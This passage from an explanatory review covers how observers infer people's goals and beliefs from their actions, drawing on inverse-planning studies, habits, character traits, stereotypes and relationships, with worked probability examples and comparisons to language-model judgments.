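Under the first rule, we learn nothing from the key's colour. Gold and silver stay equal under every rule because they are behind the same door, so Alice needs the same key for both.

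Some scenarios also included the rule that contestants lose points for taking more keys than they need. This makes each key better evidence of the contestant's plan, because without the penalty a contestant might pick up extra keys just in case.

The researchers' program, the Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine, works in two stages. First, a language model (GPT-3.5) translates the text into code. A sentence about the layout becomes a condition, and the program generates a map that meets it. A rule about keys becomes part of the definition of "unlock", which lists what must be true before someone can open a door and what changes afterwards. A sentence about Alice becomes either a series of steps or something her plan must include, such as holding a red key. The researchers give the language model two or three example translations, and the program rejects code that fails its checks.

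In the second stage, an ordinary planning algorithm finds the route to each trophy that takes the least effort, and inverse planning turns those amounts of effort into probabilities. This stage doesn't use the language model.

Distance affects which steps are efficient, and it also sets the prior, because the program treats contestants as more likely to want trophies they can reach in fewer steps. A trophy that takes four steps to reach starts out half as probable as one that takes two. This is reasonable when the trophies are equally attractive, but people often go a long way for something because it is worth more.

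The program's probabilities correlated at 0.93 with people's average ratings. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same instructions and scenarios as the participants, its ratings correlated at 0.66 with people's, and GPT-3.5's correlated at 0.10. These scores are from early 2023 and are weak evidence about current models. The researchers also used a simple prompt and left it to later work to test whether reasoning step by step first would help.

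On the different-colour scenarios, GPT-4's ratings had almost no correlation with people's, and GPT-3.5's had a negative correlation. In one of these scenarios, Alice picked up a yellow key when the gold and silver trophies were behind a yellow door. Under the scenario's rules, yellow keys could not open yellow doors. GPT-4 nevertheless rated gold and silver at 6 out of 7 and bronze at 1, with the explanation that the yellow key would open the yellow door. It relied on the usual association between keys and doors of the same colour instead of the stated rule.

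Both language models also made a mistake about distance. The silver trophy was three steps south of Alice and the bronze was five. She walked four steps south. People concluded that she wanted the bronze, since she had walked past the silver, but both models favoured the silver.

GPT-3.5 judged goals poorly, but it translated well enough for the whole program to match people closely. So understanding the sentence "keys open doors of a different colour" is a separate task from working out what it implies about Alice. The program could misunderstand the sentence, but it had a reliable method for working out the implications.

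### What the observer knows and what the agent knows

In all the game-show scenarios, Alice knows the course and its rules. Ying and colleagues left the case of contestants with mistaken beliefs for later work. Suppose that keys open only doors of a different colour, and nobody has told Alice. She assumes that a red key opens a red door, so she picks one up to get the bronze trophy behind a red door. An observer who knows the real rule, and assumes that Alice does too, will conclude that she wants the gold or silver.

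A fact about the surroundings changes what an agent's choice reveals about their goals only if the agent knows or at least suspects it. The observer therefore has to plan using the surroundings as the agent believes them to be.

In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) suggest that infants at first interpret an action using only the actual constraints on it, not the agent's beliefs about them. This usually works for adults too, because most people's beliefs about their immediate surroundings are true. But when someone acts on a false belief, the action looks senseless until the observer replaces the actual constraints with the ones the agent believes exist.

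Young children often find it difficult to judge whether another person knows a fact. Wik describes a 1983 study by Wimmer and Perner in which children of about three and a half had seen something that another person had not. The children failed to understand that the other person might not know it.

Some evidence suggests that much younger children take beliefs into account when the task doesn't require them to speak. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* reports an experiment in which a toy moved from one box to another. When two rabbit characters knew this, infants preferred to look at the rabbit that opened the new box. When the rabbits wrongly believed the toy was still in the original box, infants preferred the one that opened the original box. The preferences were slight, at 58% and 57%, but differed reliably between the two conditions.

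Other results have failed to replicate. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated an experiment that many researchers had cited as evidence that two-year-olds understand false beliefs. The team, which included two of the original researchers, tested 160 children and found no evidence that they anticipated what the agent would do. Without that anticipation, the test cannot show whether children take beliefs into account, so it is still unclear when they begin to do so.

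### The food trucks

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied how adults jointly infer what someone wants and what they believe. In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spaces. The student can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the Lebanese truck in the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

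Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best, although the Mexican truck wasn't there. He would have stopped at the first truck if he had liked Korean food best, or stayed at the second if he had liked Lebanese food best. The remaining explanation is that he wanted Mexican food and thought the truck might be behind the building. Going back to the first truck also showed that he preferred Korean food to Lebanese.

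The walk around the building makes sense only if he wanted something better than Korean food and also thought he might find it there. An observer therefore can't work out the desire first and add the belief afterwards. The model considers many combinations of beliefs and desires and calculates how well each explains the path. In simplified form:

P(beliefs, desires | path, place) ∝ P(path | beliefs, desires, place) × P(beliefs, desires)

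The probability of the path also depends on what the student learns on the way. In the model, he sees everything in his line of sight, revises his beliefs, and then chooses his next step by the softmax rule, with a small penalty for every step.

The researchers varied the trucks, the building, the starting point and the path to produce 78 scenarios. They analysed 73 and left out five that did not fit any rational agent. Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far space before he set off. The display showed the student's field of view at every step, so participants didn't have to work out what he could see. The experiment therefore tests how people use information about someone's knowledge, not whether they would think to look for it.

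In a second experiment, 176 people learned which foods the agent preferred and had to infer where each food cart was without seeing the carts. The agent preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and either of the first two carts could be closed. For example, the agent might see the cart to the north, go on to look at the one to the west, and then go back north. People concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart in the west. The agent would have passed the Burmese cart hoping to find Afghan food, found that cart closed and come back. The agent knew more about the place than the observer did, so his behaviour was evidence about the place.

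The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones. In the first, the agent knows where everything is from the start. In the second, walking costs nothing. The third leaves out mental states and uses cues such as which way the agent moves. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgments.

| Model | What the student likes | What he believed | Where the carts are |
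|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model that assumes the student knows everything failed to predict judgments about beliefs, as one would expect, but it was also worse at predicting judgments about what the student liked. A student who knew that the Mexican truck was absent would have had no reason to walk around the building and back, so the model has to treat the walk as a mistake. An observer who assumes that agents know everything will misjudge their desires as well as their beliefs.

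The other figures warrant some caution. The movement cues predicted belief judgments almost as well as the full model did, though they had ten adjustable weights and their predictions fell mostly into two clusters. The full model's 0.91 for desires comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far space and returning. Within a type, the model's predictions about desires had no detectable relation to people's ratings, possibly because those ratings hardly varied. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people infer beliefs and desires together, but weaker evidence that they calculate as precisely as the model does.

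Now suppose the observer learns that the student had read that morning that the Mexican truck wasn't coming. The observer has learned nothing new about the campus, having already seen that the truck was missing, but the walk no longer suggests that the student wanted Mexican food. It doesn't suggest that the student wanted Lebanese food either, because the student turned away from that truck. The observer might now consider a goal unrelated to lunch, such as looking for a friend.

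Baker and colleagues also note that people might describe the student's immediate goal as finding out which truck was there. Their model has no such separate goal, but it still predicts that agents will go and look when looking could lead to a better lunch. Similarly, someone who opens one cupboard after another may want to know what is in them only because they are looking for a particular item.

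### When the friend doesn't know where the chocolate is

The same distinction changes the judgment in the kitchen example. Suppose a flatmate has hidden chocolate on the top shelf of the tall cupboard and told the observer. The friend comes in and either drags a chair to the cupboard or starts opening drawers. As before, the observer's priors are 0.3 for a snack, 0.5 for water and 0.2 for the torch.

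The probabilities in this example are invented. A friend who wants a snack and knows about the chocolate drags the chair with probability 0.6 and starts with the drawers with probability 0.05. If the friend wants a snack but doesn't know about the chocolate, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5. They are 0.02 and 0.1 for someone who wants water, and 0.1 and 0.5 for someone who wants the torch.

| Does the friend know about the chocolate? | Probability of a snack if the friend drags the chair | Probability of a snack if the friend opens drawers |
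|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The observer thinks either is equally likely | 0.78 | 0.35 |

If the friend doesn't know about the chocolate, the observer shouldn't change their judgment after learning where it is. If the friend drags the chair, the probability of a snack is still 0.50. An observer who wrongly assumes that the friend knows can make a large error. If the friend opens drawers, this observer would put the probability of a snack at 0.09, because that would be a strange way to get chocolate from the top shelf. But opening drawers is a sensible way to look for a snack if you don't know where one is, and the correct probability is 0.50.

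When the observer isn't sure what the friend knows, the behaviour is also evidence about that. If the observer starts out thinking that the friend is as likely to know as not, dragging the chair raises the probability that the friend knows to 0.78, and opening drawers lowers it to 0.35. (With these numbers, the probability of knowing happens to equal the probability of a snack.)

The wording of a background fact can settle whether the person knows it. "The friend hides chocolate on the top shelf" implies that the friend knows where it is. "There is chocolate on the top shelf" leaves this open, so the observer has to consider who put it there and whether the friend was in the room.

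Facts that the person doesn't know can still explain how an action turns out. Suppose the friend opens the biscuit tin, looks inside and goes back to bed without eating. The observer might conclude that the friend wasn't hungry. If the flatmate then mentions having finished the biscuits that afternoon, the observer can explain that the friend ate nothing because the tin was empty, even though the friend didn't know that when opening it.

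## Facts about the person's habits and character

People who know the same things about a kitchen can still behave differently in it because their habits and characters differ. Facts about habits are easy to misuse because "habit" can mean two things, which should affect an observer's judgment differently.

### Recurring wants and automatic routines

Suppose the observer hears that the friend has a habit of getting hungry at midnight. This recurring want makes a snack more probable before the friend does anything, and dragging the chair is still as good a sign of hunger as before. If the observer instead hears that the friend habitually drags that chair to the cupboard, the movement is an automatic routine and no longer depends on what the friend wants tonight. In the earlier kitchen figures, the hunger raised the probability of a snack from 0.50 to 0.79, while the nightly routine lowered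 it to 0.30.

Some descriptions could refer to either a want or a routine. Suppose a friend "always goes to the top cupboard at midnight". If the friend usually comes away with chocolate, the description is probably of a want. If the friend usually opens the cupboard, closes it and goes on to the sink, it is more likely to be of a routine.

In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) tested whether people take others' habits into account when reasoning about them. They drew on learning research that distinguishes planning from habit. A planner chooses actions using knowledge of how the world works, while a habit system only stores how well each action has worked and tends to repeat the successful ones. Habits take much less computation, but they can't adjust to a change until the person or animal has experienced its results.

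In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with illness, away from the lever. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with extensive training kept pressing. An observer who assumed the pressing was planned would have wrongly concluded that these rats still wanted the food.

A simple mixture formula can represent both kinds of control:

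P(action | goal) = w × P(action | goal, planning) + (1 − w) × P(action | routine)

Here w is the probability that the person is planning this time. The goal appears only in the planning term, so as w falls, the action's likelihoods under different goals move closer together and it becomes weaker evidence about the goal.

In the kitchen example, a planner drags the chair with probability 0.10 if the goal is a snack or the torch, and 0.02 if it is water. The priors are 0.3 for the snack, 0.5 for water and 0.2 for the torch. Suppose that on autopilot the friend drags the chair with probability 0.9, whatever the goal.

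| Probability that the friend is planning (w) | Snack | Water | Torch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

(Rows may not add up to exactly one because of rounding.)

Even a one-in-ten chance that the friend is on autopilot cuts the chair's effect on the probability of a snack by more than half. In the second row, the probability of autopilot rises from 0.10 to about 0.63 once the chair moves, because the routine produces this movement nine times as often as a hungry planner does.

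If the friend departs from the routine by leaving the chair alone and opening the drawers, which the routine would never produce, the routine term is zero for every goal. The factor w then multiplies all the likelihoods equally and cancels, so opening the drawers is as informative as it would be for someone with no routine.

Even a routine can be evidence of what a person used to want, because habits form through reward. Someone who drags a chair to a cupboard without thinking probably once had a reason to reach that cupboard.

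### Predicting a commuter's route

Gershman and colleagues first asked 264 people to predict someone's route home from work on a simple map. Participants saw the commuter take the shorter of two routes either twice or eight times. Then a new shortcut opened. After two trips, 94% expected the commuter to take the shortcut, and after eight trips 86% still did.

The difference was reliable, but it may not reflect beliefs about habit. Participants who saw eight trips had more reason to think the commuter liked that route, and they had also got used to predicting it.

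The researchers then told participants that the commuter had stuck to the old route and asked why. Words such as "habit", "routine" or "usual" appeared in 43% of the explanations after two trips and 57% after eight. So people who hardly considered habit when predicting the route often used it to explain the commuter's failure to change route, even after only two trips.

Real people may miss shortcuts more often than these participants expected. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people missed half of the shortcuts that became available. The comparison is loose, since someone who misses a shortcut may not have seen it.

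In the next two experiments, participants read how many days the commuter, now called Bob, had driven home the usual way. The number ranged from 5 to 100. When the instructions mentioned that Bob might have formed a habit, the 51 participants thought he was more likely to take his old route the longer he had driven it. The average rank correlation, which measures how consistently one number rises with another, was 0.57. Even so, the probability they gave to his taking the old route levelled off at around a half. When the instructions left out habit, the correlation among 33 other participants was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

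Participants in the first version also read that the habit's strength might change with the number of trips, and they answered the questions in increasing order of days. This comes close to telling them which pattern to produce. The result shows that people know repetition strengthens habits but did not apply this to Bob's route without a prompt. An observer who hears "has driven this way a hundred times" may therefore revise less than one who hears "drives this way on autopilot".

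### Turning the wrong way

People took a person's routines into account more readily in a story about a door. A man starts a new job and learns that his office door knob will jam if he turns it counter-clockwise. Each participant judged two versions of the story, which differed in which way the knobs turn at his home. One group predicted which way he would turn the office knob. The others read that he had turned it the wrong way and trapped a colleague in the office all day, then either explained his action or rated how much they blamed him.

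| | Knobs at home turn clockwise | Knobs at home turn counter-clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted turn (0 = definitely counter-clockwise, 100 = definitely clockwise) | 83 | 41 |
| Blame (0 to 100) | 69 | 48 |
| Explained the wrong turn as habit | 9 of 41 | 32 of 41 |
| Explained it as an accident | 27 of 41 | 8 of 41 |
| Thought he wanted to trap the colleague | 5 of 41 | 1 of 41 |

The wrong turn is the same in both columns, but most participants called it a habit when it matched the knobs in his home and an accident when it did not. In a follow-up with 40 people who gave both an explanation and a blame rating, those who chose habit blamed him less than those who chose accident.

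The prediction of 41 is just below the midpoint, so participants leaned slightly toward expecting the mistake. The effect is still much larger than in the commuting studies. Gershman and colleagues suggest that people may see turning a knob as more automatic than choosing a route, or that the procedure drew attention to habit.

Two further experiments changed how likely the man was to be acting automatically. When his home knobs turned counter-clockwise, the average prediction was 33 if he turned the office knob immediately and 64 if he hesitated first. When they turned clockwise, hesitation made almost no difference (85 and 84). In the mixture formula, the knobs at home determine what the routine is, and hesitation raises w. But the man who acted immediately was also late for a meeting, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of speed from that of time pressure.

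A quick decision can also suggest certainty. Gershman and colleagues cite research by Critcher and others in which people interpreted quick decisions this way. A friend who goes straight to the cupboard may badly want the chocolate or may be following a routine.

Distraction had a similar effect to haste. Participants thought the man more likely to turn the knob the wrong way if he was thinking hard about a meeting with his boss, especially when his routine at home conflicted with the warning. They also blamed him less when he was distracted (39 versus 49), but hesitation did not affect blame. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the wrong turn was strong evidence of habit, so participants inferred a habit even if he had hesitated.

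These studies mostly measure prediction, explanation and blame. The explanation task comes closest to goal inference, but the only goal it offered was trapping a colleague, which few people would have believed in either version. None of the studies asked people to rate several plausible goals before and after learning about a routine. They show that people understand routines, but not whether people discount an action as evidence of a goal as much as the mixture formula implies they should.

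### Character and the same act with two goals

A character trait such as honesty lasts longer than a goal and applies to many situations, but it doesn't specify what the person will do in any one of them. Westra proposes in *Character and theory of mind* that observers use traits to judge which beliefs and desires a person probably has, and then use these to predict or interpret the person's actions.

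In Westra's example, a woman drops her wallet in front of Tom. If we think Tom is dishonest, we expect him to want to steal it. He might look around for witnesses and pocket it. If we think he is honest, we expect him to want to return it, but he might do the same things, looking around for the owner and pocketing the wallet to take it to the police.

For example, suppose the probability that Tom wants to steal the wallet is 0.8 if he is dishonest and 0.05 if he is honest, and that otherwise he wants to return it. He pockets it with probability 0.9 if he wants to steal it and 0.3 if he wants to return it. After he pockets it, the probability that he wants to steal it is 0.92 if he is dishonest and 0.14 if he is honest.

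Pocketing the wallet is also evidence about Tom's character. If the observer initially thinks he is as likely to be honest as dishonest, seeing him do it raises the probability that he is dishonest to 0.70. In Westra's account, a surprising action can therefore change the observer's view of the person's current aims, their character or both.

Other philosophers, including Andrews, Fiebich and Coltheart, hold that observers can predict behaviour from traits without considering beliefs and desires. For example, an observer may have learned that generous people leave large tips in restaurants. Westra objects that this rule would predict a large tip even when a friend is paying. To know when the rule applies, the observer has to consider what the person wants and believes about the situation. Andrews answers this kind of objection by saying that most situations are familiar, so rough associations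 usually work. Such associations may be enough to predict a tip, but they don't help with Tom, whose behaviour is the same under both traits.

Some philosophers doubt that stable traits exist. They cite experiments such as one in which people who had just found a dime in a phone booth were much more likely to help a stranger pick up dropped papers. Westra's account is about how observers think, so it could be right even if traits did not exist. But how far an observer *should* revise a judgment depends partly on how well traits predict behaviour. If "generous" people help only slightly more often than others, hearing that someone is generous should change the judgment only slightly.

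### Placing a mind among other minds

Traits can affect more than what someone wants. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* (Conway, Catmur and Bird, 2019) proposes that observers place each person in a "mind-space", whose dimensions are the ways minds differ, such as suspiciousness, intelligence or memory. These dimensions can be correlated. An observer who believes that suspicious people tend to be aggressive will expect someone to be more aggressive after hearing that they are suspicious.

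A standard test of theory of mind shows how a fact about someone's character can change what we expect them to do. Sally puts a ball in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves the ball to a box. The usual correct answer is that Sally will look in the basket when she returns, because she doesn't know the ball has moved. But if Sally is very suspicious, she may guess that Anne has taken it and look in the box first.

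How well a person remembers things also affects what an observer can infer about their goals. In the earlier example where the friend opened drawers, the probability that the friend wanted a snack was 0.09 if they knew about the chocolate on the top shelf. If the friend hid it there but forgets half of their hiding places, the observer should treat knowing and not knowing as equally likely, which raises the probability to 0.35.

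How much weight an observer should give a trait depends on the situation. Conway and colleagues point out that if a bear is chasing someone, an observer can predict their state of mind precisely from the situation, and knowing their character adds little. When the situation reveals less, character should count for more, provided the observer knows the person well enough to judge it.

Conway and colleagues suggest that observers assume a stranger is like the average person they have met. Someone who has mostly known untrustworthy people may therefore expect Sally to suspect Anne before learning anything about Sally. If they then hear that Sally is unusually suspicious, they may expect her to be certain that Anne has moved the ball.

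Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022) tested the theory with real people's thoughts in *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*. They filmed mock job interviews and privately asked the interviewers and candidates what they were thinking, such as how well they had performed. Then 55 participants rated these people's personalities and guessed their answers before, during and after watching the films. Participants who judged personality more accurately also tended to guess thoughts more accurately.

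When participants changed a personality rating, they tended to change their guesses about thoughts too. On average, a one-point change on a five-point personality scale went with a 1.2-point change on a 100-point scale for thoughts. The average is small partly because the relation between traits and thoughts varies from pair to pair, sometimes even in direction.

The study doesn't show that the new view of the person's character caused the new guess, because the same minute of film could have changed both. Long and colleagues sometimes showed participants the wrong person's written profile before a film to try to make them revise their personality ratings, but participants revised them no more than when the profile was right.

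### Making the facts fit together

Kunda and Thagard published a rival model in 1996 that doesn't use probabilities. *Making Sense of People* (Thagard and Kunda, 1997) explains that observers look for the interpretation that best fits everything they know. Concepts that go together have a positive link, and concepts that conflict have a negative one. A positive link is satisfied if the observer accepts both concepts or rejects both, and a negative link is satisfied if the observer accepts one and rejects the other. The best interpretation is the one whose satisfied links have the greatest total weight.

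Thagard and Kunda's main example comes from a 1980 study by Sagar and Schofield, who showed children ambiguous acts such as one student bumping into another. The children judged the same acts as more mean and threatening when the actor was Black than when the actor was White. In Thagard and Kunda's version, an observer sees someone push another person and could interpret it as a violent push or a jovial shove.

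Suppose all links have equal weight. Pushing has positive links to two interpretations, a violent push and a jovial shove, which conflict with each other. Aggressiveness fits the violent push and conflicts with the jovial shove. Either interpretation can satisfy at most four of these five links, so they tie. An observer who holds the stereotype that Black people are aggressive has a sixth link, between being Black and being aggressive. The violent interpretation can now satisfy five links, while the jovial one can still satisfy only four.

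Finding the best fit becomes very hard as the number of concepts grows, so a computer program approximates it. Each concept starts with the same small activation. Active concepts raise the activation of concepts they fit and lower the activation of concepts they conflict with. The program repeats this until the values settle, then accepts concepts whose activation is above a threshold, such as zero.

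Westra cites the same 1980 study as evidence that stereotypes suggest traits, which then affect the intentions people attribute. Both accounts can explain the result, so the study doesn't favour either one.

Bayes' rule and the program Thagard and Kunda use to model such explanations can differ when a new fact offers another explanation for someone's behaviour. Suppose a host suspects that a guest left dinner early because they were offended, then learns that the guest had a train to catch. Under Bayes' rule, the suspicion returns to its level before the guest left, but no lower. In Thagard and Kunda's program, competing explanations have a negative link even if both could be true. If that link is stronger than the one between offence and leaving early, the program rejects offence. The host would then think offence less credible than before the guest left, although having a train to catch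 is no evidence that the guest was happy.

Overlapping facts, such as "hungry at midnight" and "always raids the kitchen late", could also help distinguish the network account from the Bayesian one. If each fact has its own link to the snack in the network, hearing both would activate the snack more than hearing one. A Bayesian observer who knows about the overlap, however, would not count the habit twice. People may well count it twice, and the network would then describe them better, even though their judgment would be worse.

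The rivalry is limited because Thagard and Kunda apply the 1996 model only to fast, automatic impressions. They leave slower reasoning about the situation to the program that compares explanations. Both approaches are also flexible, because a modeller can choose links to fit a result, much as a Bayesian can choose priors.

### When a group label should matter less

Observers often know someone's group or occupation before they know anything else about them. Roth and Marsella (2026) asked 40 people about the goals, beliefs and habits of various others, including their best friend and bus drivers in general, in *Theory of mind on demand*. Participants could point to things their best friend had done, but for a bus driver they reasoned from the job or made up details, such as that he prefers being at home because he misses his family. Because they were being asked for answers, they may have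 been more willing to guess than they would be in everyday life.

A label should matter less as the observer learns more about the individual. Suppose that 60% of bakers and 40% of dentists take something sweet when they visit the kitchen at night. An observer who has watched one of them for several nights can combine the group average with what they have seen:

estimate = (k × group average + nights with something sweet) ÷ (k + nights watched)

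The label counts as much as k nights of observation, and k is larger when members of the group are alike. If k is 4 and the person took something sweet on 8 of 10 nights, the estimate is 0.74 for a baker and 0.69 for a dentist. If they took something sweet on 32 of 40 nights, the estimates are 0.78 and 0.76, so the occupation hardly matters.

A single fact can also make a label irrelevant to one question but not another. Thagard and Kunda describe an experiment in which a construction worker or an accountant failed to react to an insult. Participants rated the two men equally unaggressive, despite the stereotype that construction workers are more aggressive. But they still thought the construction worker was more likely to punch or curse. Thagard and Kunda attribute this to the social class the label also suggested, which participants associated with punching and cursing.

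This result counts against a model in which occupation affects predictions only through aggressiveness, but it is compatible with Westra's account, in which a stereotype brings a cluster of traits. It doesn't show that the participants were right, because a label should keep its influence only if it predicts something that we can't already predict from the facts about the individual.

The calculation with the baker and the dentist assumes that the observer records each night accurately. That is easy with sweets but harder with a push in a hallway. If the label makes the observer see an ambiguous push as violent, the observer may count it as independent evidence that the person is aggressive. More observations of this kind could strengthen a false stereotype instead of correcting it.

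How people hear about a group may affect whether they treat its members as individuals. In *Anti‐social learning*, Payne, Bird and Catmur (2025) replaced the immigrants in British newspaper articles with invented aliens. Participants rated a named alien's traits, then read that it had left its keys on a kitchen counter and that a janitor had moved them while it was away. They judged where the alien would look for the keys. A paranoid alien should be more likely to suspect that someone had moved them.

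In the first experiment, with 128 people, participants' predictions depended more on the individual alien's apparent paranoia after articles from the left-leaning *Guardian* than after articles from the right-leaning *Daily Mail*, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). In a second experiment, with 256 people, removing words about thoughts and feelings from the *Guardian* articles made no detectable difference. In a third, with 200 people, participants relied more on the alien's traits when the articles contained many such words than when they contained few. The effect of wording is therefore uncertain. Participants also had few individual facts to use, because each alien came with little more than a name, a picture and an article about its group.

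## Facts about relationships and roles

Some background facts are about the relationship between two people. Thomas (2026), in *Cognitive representations of social relationships and their developmental origins*, gives the example that, depending on the culture, people may eat off their spouse's plate but not off their boss's. An observer who sees one diner take food from another's plate could conclude that the food looked very good or that the two are close. If the observer then learns that they are married, their closeness is enough to explain the behaviour, and there is less reason to think the food looked very good. If the observer learns instead that they are an employee and a boss, the food probably did look very good.

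Standard inverse-planning models can't capture this distinction, because the only deterrent they include is physical effort, and reaching across a table takes the same effort whoever owns the plate. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) add a second deterrent, the discomfort of doing something too intimate for the relationship. They tested the idea in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 American adults, who read short stories about pairs of people.

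### Discomfort as a cost

In the model, the cost of something two people do together is the physical effort plus the discomfort:

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk is how far the action exposes the two people to each other, for example through saliva, touch or private information. It depends only on the action, so it is the same for any pair. Intimacy runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the closest. It doesn't measure how often people meet or how much they care about each other, since coworkers may do both and still be formal. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how quickly intimacy removes the discomfort. An intimacy of 0.5 removes half of the discomfort when γ is 1 and three quarters when γ is 2.

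Suppose two people could share a burrito by taking turns biting it. In this invented example, the risk is 4, γ is 1, their desire for the burrito is worth 2, and biting takes no effort. For close partners with an intimacy of 0.9, the discomfort is 0.4, so sharing is worth 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. For near-strangers with an intimacy of 0.1, the discomfort is 3.6, so sharing is worth −1.6. Walking away is worth 0 to both pairs. Partners who only mildly want the burrito will therefore usually share it, while near-strangers usually won't. If near-strangers do share it, their desire for it was probably worth more than 2.

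To put probabilities on this, suppose the observer thinks the desire is equally likely to be mild (2) or strong (4), and that the pair can only share or walk away. Under the softmax rule with β at 1, the probability of a strong desire becomes:

| Relationship | If they share the burrito | If they walk away |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Near-strangers | 0.78 | 0.33 |

When the partners share, the judgment barely moves from 0.50, because they would probably have shared anyway. Walking away is much more informative, because only a lack of interest would have stopped them from sharing. For the strangers, sharing is more informative than walking away.

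### What people concluded from the stories

In one of the stories, Carissa and Josh go to a hot-dog stand during a basketball game and find that they have only enough cash for one hot dog. They then either leave without it, cut it in half with a knife and eat separate portions, or take turns biting it. Some participants read that there were clean plastic knives next to the stand, and others that the nearest knives were in a restaurant on the far side of the arena.

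In the first two experiments, the story described the relationship as maximally formal, somewhat formal, somewhat intimate or maximally intimate. Participants rated how much the pair would like the food before and after learning what the pair did, and the researchers analysed how much each person's rating changed. Participants already knew the relationship when they gave the first rating, so they were using it to interpret a new action. They never had to reinterpret an earlier action after learning something new about the relationship, for example, that two apparent strangers were married.

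People's judgments followed the pattern in the table. They treated sharing as stronger evidence of desire when the relationship was formal, and declining to share as stronger evidence of low desire when the relationship was intimate. They also inferred a greater desire when eating the food took more work.

When the story didn't say where the knives were, participants also used the relationship to guess how hard it was to get one. They were more likely to think it was hard when a formal pair bit the same hot dog than when an intimate pair did. A formal pair would have had a good reason to fetch a knife, so something had probably stopped them.

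The next two experiments tested the reverse inference. Participants knew how much the pair wanted the food and judged their relationship. Biting from the same food suggested a closer relationship, but less so when both people were very hungry or a knife was far away, because the hunger or distance partly explained the bite.

In the burrito example, suppose the observer thinks the pair are as likely to be close partners as near-strangers, then sees them bite the same burrito. Without a knife, the probability that they are partners rises to 0.83 if their desire is mild, but only to 0.62 if it is strong. If their desire is mild and a knife is available for one unit of effort, the probability rises to 0.92, because strangers would now have cut the burrito. If the knife takes three units of effort, it rises to 0.86.

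### The actions nobody took

The knife, like the missing biscuit tin in the kitchen, changes the judgment even though nobody touches it. In the maze studies, the layout determined the possible moves and the researchers set the penalty for each one. But the options in an everyday story are open-ended, and nobody has drawn up a similar list for a basketball game.

Chen and colleagues use a language model (Llama 3.3) to fill this gap. They give it the story, what the pair did and the question the participants answered, and ask which other actions the two people were realistically choosing between. It usually proposes two to four. In separate queries, they have it rate each action from 0 to 6 for how fully it gets the pair what they wanted, how much effort it takes and how much it exposes them to each other. They don't tell the model which action the pair took when it makes these ratings, and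 they tell it to ignore the pair's relationship when rating exposure.

The language model's work ends there. A fixed formula combines its ratings into a value for each action:

value = (weight × desire × how fully the action satisfies it) − (weight × effort) − (weight × discomfort)

The three weights differ. Inverse planning then uses the chosen action to infer whatever the story left out. A more ambitious version of this division of labour uses programs that also generate the structure of the model for each new situation.

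The list of alternatives can change the answer considerably. Eating from the same burrito looks like a sign of hunger if the language model lists only walking away as an alternative, but like a sign of closeness if it lists cutting the burrito in half. The researchers repeated the procedure 20 times for each version of each story to allow for this variation. Predictions about the physical surroundings varied more from run to run than predictions about desire or intimacy. The study was designed to compare models that all used the same list, and it did not check whether people think of the same alternatives. It therefore supports the formula more than it supports the language model as an account of how people think of options.

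### How well the model fits

The full model's predictions correlated at 0.991 with people's average changes in judgment when they inferred desire, and at 0.987 when they inferred the relationship. The noise ceiling was 0.997 in both cases. The predictions for each of the 16 stories used weights fitted to people's judgments on the other 15.

They also tested two reduced models. The first leaves out discomfort, which makes it an ordinary inverse-planning model. It correctly predicts that people who go to more trouble for food want it more, but its predictions hardly change with the relationship, and it can't infer a relationship. The second keeps only discomfort, so it treats a risky action as a direct sign of closeness. It predicts that biting the same hot dog suggests intimacy, but it doesn't capture the effects of hunger or a distant knife, and it can't infer how much someone wants the food.

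The correlations of 0.99 overstate how well the models fit, because each point is an average over many participants and all 16 stories, which hides errors about particular stories and differences between people. The researchers had planned to rely mainly on a stricter measure, the probability each model assigned to individual participants' ratings, and made the correlation their main measure only later. By the stricter measure, the full model still did best in all six experiments, but sometimes only narrowly. The discomfort-only model did almost as well when participants knew the desire and the effort and judged the relationship, and the ordinary model did almost as well when they knew the relationship and the effort and judged the desire. This suggests that the relationship reliably affects how people interpret a shared meal, but that its effect is modest compared with that of whether the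 pair ate at all.

Chen and colleagues also changed the model after looking at its errors. In the revised version, when an action is surprising, the observer gives more weight to alternative actions that are relevant to the question. For example, someone judging whether a knife was nearby thinks more about fetching one. Without this change, the full model predicted individual ratings no better than the ordinary model in two of the six experiments. In both, participants knew the relationship and judged desire and the surroundings together. The idea is sensible, but it needs to be tested on new data.

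The experiments also provide little evidence about the shape of the discomfort curve. The best value of γ ranged from 0.32 in one experiment to 3.10 in another. A relationship halfway between formal and intimate keeps 80% of the discomfort at the first value and 12% at the second. Chen and colleagues advise against interpreting such differences, because a single set of weights for all six experiments predicted people's judgments nearly as well.

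### Beyond food

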